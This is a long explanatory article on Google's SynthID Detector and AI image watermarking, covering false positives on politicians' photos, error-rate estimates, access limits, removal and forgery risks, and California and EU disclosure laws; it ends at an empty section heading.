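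Altered copies of politicians' photographs are common enough that the third explanation is worth checking. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes an X account that shared manipulated versions of real photographs posted by Lee Anderson, another Reform UK MP. One version made most of Anderson's supporters appear Asian. Another changed the ethnicity of some supporters and altered a sign to read "Reform Yookay welcomes clueless voters".

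If someone checked one of those copies and found a watermark, the result would be correct for the copy but would not apply to Anderson's original. As with the McConnell pictures, people could easily apply the result to the wrong picture.

This explanation is weaker for Full Fact's five images, because politicians had shared them. If the files came from the politicians' own posts, a stranger can't have altered them afterwards. A politician could still have reposted a picture that somebody else had already edited. The politician's account of it would then be weak evidence, since only the person who supplied the picture would know its history.

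### A real photograph with a real watermark

A case from the United States five weeks later illustrates the second explanation. On 28 November, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph on X of himself and his father watching a college football game. Novak (2026) reports in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* that users ran it through synthid.com and OpenAI's checking page, and that it was flagged as AI. Readers then added a correction through Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts. The note read, "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool."

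The next day Khanna wrote that he had used AI to blur one of the family pictures in the background for privacy. In a second post, quoted by Hartley (2026) in *Dem Rep Clears Up AI Mystery in Photo With Dad*, Khanna mentioned "some family photos" and shared what he called the original, with only those pictures blocked out. He added that an odd-looking vent in the room was "really like that". Novak accepts that the photograph was real.

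By that account, the detector was right, because an OpenAI tool had edited the file, but the note was wrong to call the photo "AI-generated", because the detector's result covers both making and editing. Marsden reports in *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note* that Khanna also said he and his father really had watched most of the game. Some commenters had already concluded that he had invented the scene, and one asked why he would "fake a picture of you and your dad watching a game". The note was still there when Novak's article appeared on Monday evening.

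The edit may also have changed more than Khanna intended. According to Political Wire's *Ro Khanna's Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026), viewers had spotted garbled lettering as well as distorted family photographs. Blurring a few picture frames shouldn't garble lettering elsewhere, so the tool may have redrawn the entire image. If so, even the parts that looked untouched were AI-generated copies of what the camera recorded. An ordinary blur or a black box would have hidden the relatives without changing the rest of the photograph.

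Khanna had an advantage over most people whose photographs are flagged, because he knew what had been done to the picture and could produce another version. Many people still didn't believe him, as Novak (2026) writes in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*. Politicians who didn't know why the site had flagged their photographs would find it even harder to convince people.

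### What "made or edited" covers

Google treated AI generation and AI editing as one question long before the public site opened. When Kohli and Richardson announced image checks in Gemini in 2025, they wrote that users could find out whether Google AI had "generated" or "edited" a picture. That wording accurately describes what the watermark shows, because an AI tool adds the same mark to a finished picture whether it started from a written prompt or somebody's photograph, and the decoder looks for that mark in both cases.

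People want to know whether the picture is misleading, which depends on what the AI changed. The results in two other cases involving US politicians were much the same as for Khanna's photograph.

The first is a picture that Donald Trump posted in mid-October to show restoration work at the White House, with a worn column beside a restored one. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) reports that Google's detector flagged it as "made or edited with OpenAI". Reddit users noticed that the restored column had a different number of steps on each side, and that neither number matched the "before" picture. The camera angle and fine details were also suspiciously similar in the two halves. Most likely, someone took the "before" photograph and had AI repair the column. If so, the photograph is of a real place, but AI added the restoration it was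 supposed to prove.

The second is a set of pictures from around the end of November that supposedly showed Trump kissing his assistant, Natalie Harp, on a golf course. Novak found a watermark from OpenAI's tools in them. Two AI classifiers had wrongly classified the image as real, ZeroGPT rating it "93% real" and imagedetector.com giving its result with high confidence. After the Khanna case, Novak relied on the lack of any reliable report of the kiss rather than treating the watermark as final. He also noted that the woman's face doesn't match Harp's and that the words on Trump's hat are jumbled in the sharper version.

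The same kind of result applied to a harmless retouch, an edit that probably faked the evidence, and a scene that was almost certainly invented. A small edit can change the whole meaning of a photograph, so "edited" does not mean harmless. Gemini's account of the picture with Grimace, which Novak tested on launch day, shows the opposite risk, because the chatbot mistook a wholly invented scene for a real photograph with one addition.

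Full Fact's own practice is a good model. *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (Bayley, 2026) debunks a picture of a damaged tower in Riyadh after a Houthi attack. The tower really had been damaged, so readers needed to know what the damage looked like, and the fact check points them to photographs that the Saudi authorities had shared.

### What a more exact answer would need

The obvious improvement is to show where in a picture the watermark is. The site already does the equivalent for video and audio, and the early version for testers could indicate areas of an image. This would be very helpful for photographs edited with a tool that marks only the part it changes. A mark confined to one corner of a family snapshot would suggest a retouch, while a mark across a politician's face would be a reason to look for the original.

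A map of the watermark would help less with a tool that redraws the whole picture. If that happened to Khanna's photograph, the map would show the watermark everywhere, just as it would for an invented scene, because it would mark every pixel the AI tool had written, even where the content hadn't changed.

Another option is to record in the payload whether the tool started from text alone or from an uploaded picture. This needs only one bit, and the partners' version of the image watermark carries 136. The site could then show users that an AI tool had edited an existing image, and the note on Khanna's post might have been more accurate. But the tool couldn't determine whether the uploaded picture was real. Someone could generate a fake with one tool, ask another to adjust the colours, and get the label "edited". After heavy editing, the payload is also harder to read than the watermark itself,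 so the site would often have to label the most degraded copies "made or edited".

To find out what changed, a user needs the earlier version or a reliable description of the edit. A signed record can provide that description if it is still attached, as it was for Berg's photograph. Otherwise, someone has to find the original, as Full Fact did with the picture of Shabana Mahmood.

In the meantime, Google could add a plain sentence to each positive result saying that the file may be a real photograph with a small AI edit. Experiments on label wording can help show whether readers would take in such a sentence.

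### What five images show about the error rate

Five flagged images can show that a problem exists, but they can't show how common it is without a count of the unmarked images that people checked. Even if all five were false positives, they would fit very different error rates:

| Unmarked images checked | Error rate if five were wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
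| 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If Full Fact had uploaded a random sample of politicians' photographs, the share wrongly flagged would be a rough estimate of the error rate. But if it was investigating complaints about wrong results, the five images are the errors that came to light among an unknown number of checks by the public. People rarely write to a fact-checker about correct results on ordinary photographs.

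Still, five false positives in those two weeks would be unlikely if errors were random and very rare. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one unmarked image in 100,000, and people checked 50,000 real photographs from politicians in that time, which seems generous. The expected number of false positives would be 0.5, and the chance of five or more would be about one in 6,000. So either the true rate was higher, at least for some kinds of picture, or some of the five had been through an AI tool after all. Errors may also cluster, because a single weakness in the decoder could affect many photographs if one party used the same camera, editing software and template for all of them.

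That last possibility is perhaps the most important for Google to rule out, because even if the average error rate is low, a photographer's usual way of working could trigger the detector every time.

The later cases don't test whether Google's update worked. Khanna admitted using AI, and the golf-course pictures are almost certainly fake, so the site was supposed to find a watermark in both cases. A proper test would start by running Full Fact's five files through the updated detector. Clearing them would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a higher threshold could also make the detector miss a real but weak watermark. The test would therefore also need to include lightly edited AI pictures, to see whether the update had made the detector miss more of them.

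Measuring the false positive rate would take many more photographs, all with a known history: camera originals, copies edited without AI, and copies downloaded from social media. If 3,000 of them produced no false alarms, the rate would probably be below one in 1,000, because a detector with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. It would take about 300,000 photographs to show in the same way that the rate is below one in 100,000. Because the site limits daily uploads, Google would have to run that test itself or give outside researchers special access.

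## Limits on using the detector, and the risks behind them

The daily limit on uploads is one of four conditions of use that Rijo reports from the site's terms and FAQ, besides the sign-in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account:

- Google limits the number of checks a day.
- Users may not check files in bulk with software.
- Google deletes each upload once the site has returned a result.
- Google keeps a signature of the file, a kind of short-lived fingerprint, for 24 hours.

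Google's quota for Gemini is about 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files in any 24 hours, with at most five minutes of video and three hours of audio in total. The site's limits may differ.

Deletion matters because Google asks for the best available copy, which is often the original. An original photograph may include when and where it was taken, or come from a source whom a journalist has promised to protect. A picture can't normally be rebuilt from its signature, but the signature could show that a picture someone already has matches one uploaded in the past day. Because users sign in, Google could in principle also link the upload to an account. A reporter with a leaked photograph might reasonably prefer other checks.

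The signature may help Google notice when someone keeps uploading the same file, though that is a guess about its purpose.

### What a detector's answers reveal

The restrictions probably exist mainly to protect the watermark. Journalists applied for the earlier version through Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, which required a work email address linked to a Google account "for security reasons for SynthID".

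Google keeps the decoder secret, so outsiders can learn how it behaves only by submitting files and looking at the results. One result reveals very little, but someone who could submit unlimited files could learn a good deal about what the decoder responds to and use that to change its results. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many queries per second a detector accepts.

A numerical score or a map of the watermark also gives an attacker more information than a yes or no. *PP-Mark* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of watermark, warns that attackers can optimise against a public detection score. This may be why the public site, unlike the testers' version, doesn't show where the watermark is in a still image, although Google hasn't given that reason.

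Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. They mainly aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for someone who can only submit files and see the results. They consider this more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has a copy of the decoder.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker might want to remove the watermark from a fake so that the detector finds nothing, or forge one on a real picture so that the detector reports it as AI-generated. Constantin noted at the launch that people can sometimes remove a watermark.

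Forgery does more damage to the detector's usefulness. Suppose again that people check 1,000 suspicious pictures, that AI made 500 of them, and that 300 of those have a readable mark. If the detector itself makes no mistakes, 30 removals and 30 forgeries have very different effects:

| | Watermark detected | Share of these that are real | Watermark not detected | Share of these that are AI-made |
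|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 300 | 0% | 700 | 29% |
| 30 marks removed | 270 | 0% | 730 | 32% |
| 30 marks forged | 330 | 9% | 670 | 30% |

Removing marks barely changes what a negative result means, because so many AI-made pictures never had a readable mark. Forging marks on real pictures makes positive results unreliable, and those are the results people have most reason to trust. The damage could be worse than readers would expect from the 9% figure, because forgers would choose pictures that somebody wants to discredit, such as a photograph of a politician taking a bribe or of soldiers beating a prisoner.

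A forged mark also does more harm as public trust in the detector grows. Many people doubted Ro Khanna's photograph even after he explained his edit. Someone whose genuine photograph carried a forged mark would have no edit to explain, and might not know why the detector had flagged it.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) points out that a company could answer an accusation by showing that the disputed content lacks its watermark. Forgery threatens that defence, because an attacker could add OpenAI's watermark, for example, to something that OpenAI's tools never made.

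### How Google can make attacks harder

Query limits only work if the service can tell users apart, which gives Google a reason to require an account. They don't stop someone with several accounts or a lot of patience, but they make an attack slower and more expensive. Google also has to limit other ways of checking for the watermark, since an attacker could learn from Gemini's answers too.

A second defence is to make each mark depend on the picture it is in. If SynthID added the same pattern to everything, a pattern taken from one picture would work on any other. Gowal and colleagues therefore train the system with an extra penalty for marks that still work when moved to a different picture. This makes such transfers less likely to work, but the researchers don't claim that it rules them out.

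Google can also update the decoder when it learns of a new attack. But if an old type of mark is easy to forge, Google must either keep accepting it or stop recognising the AI pictures that genuinely carry it.

The strongest defence against forgery that the paper describes is a database of fingerprints. When an AI tool makes a picture, the company stores a compact description of it. To pass a later check, a picture needs both the right payload and a matching fingerprint. A news photograph with a forged mark would fail because no AI tool produced it. These fingerprints are separate from the signatures that the site keeps for 24 hours, which describe the files people upload for checking.

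Gowal and colleagues note that the storage cost would require rules about how long to keep each fingerprint. If a company kept them for a year, the system would have to either ignore the watermark in older AI pictures or accept it without the extra protection. Storing fingerprints would also be difficult with partners such as Apple, which now marks family photographs that people have tidied up on their phones. Many owners would object to having fingerprints of those photographs in a central database.

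### The case for wider access

Opening the site removed several barriers. The earlier form was for active journalists and verification professionals with a news organisation's email address. Applicants could describe themselves as freelance, but Google said on the form that it could not grant access to anyone without such an address. It also said that it might be unable to support organisations in some countries for legal reasons, and successful applicants could wait a few weeks for a reply. A freelancer with an ordinary Google account can now check a picture within minutes.

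The sign-in rule still excludes some people, and Google offered Simons no alternative such as an email login. Security is a reason to require some kind of account, but not obviously one from a large technology company. Google could let people sign in by email with a smaller daily allowance, or offer one or two checks without an account. Either option would make attacks slightly easier, but the site is meant for anyone who comes across a suspicious picture.

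The ban on bulk checking is a bigger problem for newsrooms and researchers. If a newsroom received 2,000 pictures after an earthquake, one person would need 200 days to check them all at Gemini's rate of 10 a day. Staff can check the few pictures they plan to publish, but they can't use the site to sort the whole collection.

Google sells businesses the AI Content Detection API, which software can query. But InfoQ (2026) describes it as analysing an image for pixel-level artefacts, noise patterns and other irregularities, which makes it closer to an AI classifier than to a watermark check. The API accepts only images, and Google says it doesn't keep them.

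The limit of 10 images a day most hinders researchers who want to measure the site's false positive rate. Testing for an error rate of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 photographs, which would take 300 days to check. Testing for one in 100,000 requires 300,000 photographs and would take about 82 years. So the limits that protect the watermark also prevent outsiders from testing Google's statement that false positives are very rare.

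*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this a trust asymmetry, in which viewers, auditors and regulators have to rely on the company that controls the detector. Google could reduce the problem without lifting the limits for everyone. Approved researchers could submit a large set of photographs of known origin and get back only the number flagged. That number would be enough to estimate the error rate and would reveal much less about the decoder than 300,000 separate answers. Google could then return the few flagged photographs under a confidentiality agreement so the researchers could look for a common cause.

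### Watermarks that anyone could check

A more ambitious solution is a watermark that people can check on their own computers, without asking Google. Publishing the detector's secret key would not be a safe way to do this. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* explains that many watermarking schemes use the same key to add and detect the mark, so anyone who could check for the mark could also forge it.

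Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that can't create new ones. C2PA metadata already works this way, but its signature is attached to the file and easily lost. The proposal is to hide the signature in the picture itself.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) starts with a simple version. Write x for the picture, sk for the private key and pk for the public key. The company does three things:

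1. It calculates h = Hash(x), a short code that depends on the content of the picture.
2. It signs the code: σ = Sign(sk, h).
3. It hides σ in the picture, which gives a copy x′ that looks the same and has the same code, so Hash(x′) = Hash(x).

A person who finds x′ recalculates h, reads σ out of the pixels and runs Verify(pk, h, σ). A forger without the private key can't make a valid signature for a new picture. Copying σ from another picture fails too, because the two pictures have different codes.

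The simple version can't be forged as long as the signature method is sound and no two natural pictures are likely to share a code. But it isn't robust, because ordinary editing can make the check fail by changing the code or damaging the hidden signature.

The two requirements for the code conflict. It has to stay the same when compression or cropping changes many pixels, but it also has to differ between any two different pictures to prevent forgery. If small changes didn't affect the code, altering a face in a crowd might not affect it either, and the doctored picture would still have a valid signature.

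Gowal and colleagues want to use signatures to make SynthID publicly checkable, but they expect to need larger payloads. SynthID-O carries 136 bits, while Ed25519, a widely used type of signature, takes 512, all of which must be read correctly. In DeepMind's benchmark, SynthID-O read 99.59% of bits correctly after edits of random strength. If each bit had that chance independently, all 512 would be right only about 12% of the time (0.9959^512). After the harshest edits, when accuracy fell to 98.07% per bit, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

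Those figures are too pessimistic in one way, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures and leave other pictures intact. Error correction would also help, but it needs even more bits. The present detector can report a watermark without reading the payload, but a signature with uncorrected errors cannot be verified.

Newer proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *PP-Mark* ties each check to the circumstances in which the AI model generated the picture, so an attacker can't pass just by raising a detection score. Its designers proved that forgery is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions and tested the method on two image models.

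*DHMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for text, describes a more modest use of the same technique in a system called PVMark. A company using PVMark keeps its detector's key secret but supplies a proof that it ran the detector correctly. A similar proof for SynthID could have helped reporters at The Intercept, who couldn't tell which of Gemini's three answers, if any, came from the detector. But users would still have to send their files to Google, and Google would still have to limit their checks.

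Even an unforgeable mark wouldn't settle every dispute. *DHMark* deliberately claims only that a text contains evidence authorised by the issuer, not that the whole document is unaltered. Similarly, a signature in Khanna's photograph could have confirmed that the mark came from OpenAI, which nobody disputed, but it couldn't have shown that the football game on the television was real.

Changing over would also be slow. Files that already carry the old mark would still need the existing detector, so Google would have to keep it, and probably its limits, for years. Each partner would also have to guard its private key, because anyone who stole it could sign forgeries that pass every check.

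## Laws on marking and detecting AI media

California amended its AI Transparency Act a week before Google opened SynthID Detector to the public. The act, which began as a 2024 bill, SB 942, requires AI companies to offer free detection tools. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, camera makers and sites that host AI models. A second amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026, the day the state enacted it.

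The close timing doesn't show that the law caused the launch. Google DeepMind presents the opening as the next step after testing the site with journalists and media professionals. Simons, who asked Google about the sign-in rule, reports no legal reason for that rule or for the launch.

### Who has to mark what

The act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Before SB 1000, it covered only producers of systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Text generators count as generative AI in the bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), but the marking duties apply only to images, video and audio. Midjourney and xAI, which are not on Google's list of SynthID partners, presumably have to mark their images too, though they can use a method other than SynthID.

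The act exempts video games whose content users don't generate and, until 2029, assistive technology. The assistive technology exemption follows an objection from Disability Rights California, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Some people with conditions such as cerebral palsy use an AI voice in place of natural speech, and marking it as AI-made could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. A company that falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

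Everyone else must put a hidden disclosure in the media their systems create or alter, as far as this is technically feasible. It has to convey the following, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system "created or altered the content"

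The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, work with the company's checking tool, and fit widely recognised industry standards.

Neither a watermark nor metadata does all of this well, because C2PA metadata is easily lost and a watermark can hold little data. The option of a link helps, because the watermark then needs only an identifier that leads to a fuller record. A unique number for each of the 180 billion images and videos that Google had marked by October would take 38 bits, well within the 136 bits of the partners' image watermark. But Google would have to keep a record for every file.

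TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a similar arrangement in the C2PA standard. If a file loses its signed record, a watermark or fingerprint can lead a checker to a copy stored elsewhere. The act doesn't name C2PA, so companies can use other standards.

The act's "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard may be hard to enforce. Meta's watermark, for example, often failed to survive cropping in a Reuters test. Cropping is easy, but Meta could reply that no better watermark was technically feasible. The act sets no test for deciding whether that is true.

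The last item on the list is also ambiguous. It could mean that the disclosure must specify whether AI created or altered the file, or only that it did one of the two. The first reading seems more sensible, because the second would add almost nothing to a mark found only on AI-made or AI-altered files. If the first is right, the hidden disclosure in Ro Khanna's football photograph should have recorded an alteration. SynthID Detector's phrase "made or edited" doesn't distinguish between the two.

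SB 1000 also excludes "minor modification" by AI from the marking duty. Its list includes sharpening, resizing, cropping, removing noise from audio, and changing the brightness, contrast, colour or file format. Blurring isn't on the list, so Khanna's edit would still need a disclosure, while brightening the same photograph would not. The list is easy to apply, but it covers edits regardless of their effect, so using AI to crop a weapon out of a picture could still count as a minor modification.

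The original act also required companies to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. Josh Becker, the state senator behind both bills, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy opposed the removal because visible labels are the easiest way for people to see where content came from. The loss is probably small, since anyone planning to deceive could have declined the label.

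### How SynthID Detector compares

The act calls the required checker a "disclosure verification tool". The tool only has to recognise the company's own output, so a company could comply with a page like OpenAI's. If every company did that, people checking a suspicious picture would again have to guess which page to try.

A shared site, which SB 1000 expressly permits, avoids that problem. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists this permission among the changes for companies already covered. A company can direct users to another organisation's tool if that tool complies with the act, can read the company's disclosures, and is clearly accessible from the company's AI product. Apple already links to synthid.com in a support document, though that may not be prominent enough. Partners that rely on the site also fail to comply with the act if the site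 does not meet its requirements.

Google doesn't have to use the site to comply. It could argue that the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome meet some or all of the requirements. The table covers only the website, and its verdicts are interpretations of the act, not legal rulings.

| The act's requirement | SynthID Detector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checks images, video and audio | Accepts all three | Met |
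| Free | Free | Met |
| Open to the public, with reasonable security limits | Requires an account and limits daily checks | Unclear |
| Accepts uploads or links | Accepts uploads; support for links is unconfirmed | Met if uploads are enough, otherwise unclear |
| Can be used without visiting the company's website | Other Google products check for Google's marks | Unclear |
| Shows any system provenance data it detects | Reports the watermark but doesn't read C2PA metadata | Unclear |
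| Collects only strictly necessary personal information | Requires a Google, OpenAI or Apple account | Unclear |
| Retains only strictly necessary personal information | Deletes the upload after the check but keeps a signature for 24 hours | Met for the upload, unclear for the signature |
| Collects feedback from users and acts on it | Google used feedback from early testers | Unclear for the public site |

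The word "or" in "upload content or provide" a link makes it unclear whether a tool must accept links. A tool that accepts only uploads seems to comply, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) interprets the requirement, which SB 1000 left unchanged, as covering both. Links would help people who find a video online and can't easily download it.

Under the act, a company can't make access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary for compliance, but it can impose reasonable limits to counter demonstrable risks to the security of its AI system or to prevent malicious use. Requiring users to sign in could count as such a limit, but accepting accounts from only three companies is harder to justify on security grounds.

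The site is perhaps weakest on the requirement that the check work without a visit to the company's website. The act's example is an application programming interface (API), which lets other software run the check. Google's AI Content Detection API fits this poorly because it works more like an AI classifier than a watermark check. According to Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images*, it is also in private preview, so users must request access. Gemini and Chrome come closer to meeting the requirement for Google's own media, but they don't recognise partners' marks. OpenAI opened its checks to developers' software on 31 July, two days before the act took effect.

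The site also ignores the signed record in a Google picture, so it doesn't show the model or time of creation even when the record names them. Google could argue that the act covers only data the tool "detected", and that this tool doesn't look for metadata. But that reading would reward a company for building a less capable checker, which seems contrary to the act's purpose.

The act doesn't set a maximum error rate for these tools or require companies to publish their tools' error rates. Full Fact found that the site had flagged five apparently real photographs. Even if all five results were wrong, they would not clearly put Google in breach. The closest requirement is that companies collect feedback on how well their tools work and use it whenever they try to improve them.

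### Platforms, cameras and penalties

The Assembly committee describes California's approach as a three-step plan: label AI-generated content "fake", label much real content "real", and display those labels online. Only the first step is in force.

| Start date | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026, revised 30 September | AI companies | Add hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool |
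| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance data |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host AI models | Don't knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users include provenance data, switched on by default |

The platform rules cover social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. AB 2713, another bill enacted on 30 September, requires these platforms to indicate when provenance data identifies content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device (CalMatters, 2026). They must also name the AI system or device and let users inspect the data.

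The most useful rule for people who check pictures may be the one that bars platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from uploads or downloads, as far as technically feasible. If platforms leave a picture's signed record in place, someone could download the picture and check it in Gemini or on OpenAI's page, although a screenshot would still lose the record.

This rule may help SynthID less, because platforms have to act only on data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a platform might argue that Google's own watermark doesn't. Becker warned of this gap when explaining why SB 1000 requires hidden disclosures to work with industry standards. A watermark that leads to a C2PA record might satisfy both rules.

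The standard penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a year's penalties would total about $1.8 million, which is little for Google but could ruin a small developer. Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, so a politician whose real photograph the detector wrongly flagged could not sue under this act.

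### The European Union's marking rule

National Law Review reports that AB 853 delayed California's act to align its start date with that of the EU's AI Act. Becker called the coordination between the two governments unprecedented, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. This exemption leaves more to interpretation than California's list of minor modifications.

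The biggest difference is text, which SynthID Detector doesn't accept. A reply on Google's developer forum confirms that there is no public tool for checking text from Google's hosted Gemini models. Google's open-source text detector works only for people who run their own models and manage their own keys. OpenAI's October announcement about marking text concerned the EU, where the law covers text.

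A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked signatories to provide a free detector, or another interface, for checking content from their own systems. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the working group responsible for the code's marking and detection rules. They said that California's act "played an instrumental role" in shaping those rules and that the two are aligned. Their comments appeared in an announcement celebrating the act, so they had little reason to dwell on the differences.

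The chairs gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking requirement.

Breaking Article 50 can also cost much more than breaking California's act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

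### Open models and people who ignore the law

The main objection to these laws is that they bind the companies least likely to cause the worst harm. Someone planning a serious deception can use an open-weight model without the marking step. The Assembly committee's analysis notes that people have used open-source models to make fake nude pictures of real people, including children. People willing to do that are unlikely to comply with a labelling rule.

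California's legislators have tried to close part of this gap by removing the user threshold, so small developers have the same duties as Google. From January, sites that let Californians download a model's code or weights also can't knowingly offer models that lack the required disclosures. This should make unmarked models harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies people already have, and hosts outside California's jurisdiction may ignore it.

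The act also gives a company 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice once it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system. If the licensee does neither, the company must report it to the attorney general. But companies don't have to look for violations, so the procedure is unlikely to catch an anonymous person with a modified copy on a home computer.

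Bad actors can also misuse AI tools that add watermarks. The committee describes how someone who knows nothing about how the watermark works could use such a tool "like a copy machine", feeding in a real photograph and getting it back unchanged except for an added watermark. Checking the fingerprint database that Gowal and colleagues explored would not expose the trick, because the tool did produce the copy and would have stored its fingerprint. A disclosure that the tool had altered an existing picture would help a little, but the best evidence would be the original photograph.

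That makes the camera rule the most promising answer to the objection, since it doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation. The owner of a photograph with a valid signed record from the camera can use that record to rebut a false accusation, even if somebody has circulated a watermarked copy. But the rule applies only to devices first produced for sale from 2028, so for years many real photographs will lack one.

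## How people read an AI label, or the lack of one

Three days after the public site opened, the Polish technology magazine iMagazine argued that the site would help forgers. Its article, *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026), predicts that the average person will treat "not detected" as a certificate of authenticity, because Google's official checker found nothing. A forger would only have to make the fake with an open-weight model, run it through the site and point to the result. Ziv's *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (2026) had similarly warned in August that such tools could create false confidence in content marked as genuine.

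Google warns on the site that SynthID Detector is not a general AI detector and that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, but the warning helps only if people take it into account.

Experiments on AI labels can test both the objection and the reply, at least indirectly. When a platform labels only some AI pictures, its users have to decide what a missing label means.

### Pictures without a label

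In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labels on some pictures make unlabelled ones seem more genuine. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts each, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. A third of the participants saw no labels. For the rest, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

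Labelling an AI image lowered its rating by about 0.09. When people saw labels on other posts, they rated an unlabelled image 0.019 higher, a change about a fifth as large. This would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.52, for example.

Some of that increase was justified, because some of the images were real photographs. Ratings of the photographs rose by 0.024, while ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The study was too small to establish whether the two increases differ.

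Even if unlabelled AI images did gain the full 0.019, labels would lower the average rating of AI images if more than about 17% of the images had them (0.019 / (0.019 + 0.091)). This assumes that the gain doesn't depend on how many images have labels. Even if the average fell, the gain would tend to go to people who set out to deceive, since they are the most likely to avoid a label.

Other studies differ on how much labelling only some AI content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found this effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Labels on earlier images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but they also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects apparently cancelled out.

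These results support a mild version of the objection. People seem somewhat reassured by a missing label, but much less than iMagazine expects them to be by a negative result.

### Real pictures with false captions

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a different kind of false reassurance. They showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked them to answer yes or no to whether they believed each post's claim. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims were true. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

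The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't. The first row is based on the published percentages, and the other rows are estimates from the odds ratios in the study's statistical model.

| Type of post | Change in correct answers with labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Up about 3 points, from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| True claim, AI image | Down about 5 points |
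| False claim, human-made image | Down about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

One of the posts in the third row used a press photograph to support a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl. The picture correctly had no label because no AI was involved, but participants apparently took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. SynthID Detector would also correctly find no watermark in such a photograph.

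Google's warning covers only AI-made files that the detector can't recognise, so someone could understand it fully and still wrongly think that a clean result supports the caption.

### Whether a warning helps

The little evidence on whether a warning prevents the mistake it does address isn't encouraging. Research on fact-checkers' warnings has found an "implied truth effect", in which people believe unflagged headlines more when other headlines carry a warning. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Google's warning is a similar explanation, although it has the advantage of appearing on the site where people get their results.

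In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants who would see labels first learned that the platform's system labelled images that might be AI-generated. The explanation was about images, but these participants still used the labels to judge claims.

Many of them also doubted the labels. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49% said they had noticed human-made images labelled as AI. The questions may have prompted some of these answers. But people can apparently rely on a labelling system they distrust, so a warning that only makes them more doubtful may not change their conclusions much.

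Marking genuine content may work better. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe research in which adding a "Verified" label to some headlines countered the implied truth effect. People no longer had to guess whether an unmarked headline had passed a check. YouTube similarly uses C2PA metadata to label some videos "Captured with a camera". SynthID Detector can't do this because it doesn't read that metadata.

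### True content with an AI label

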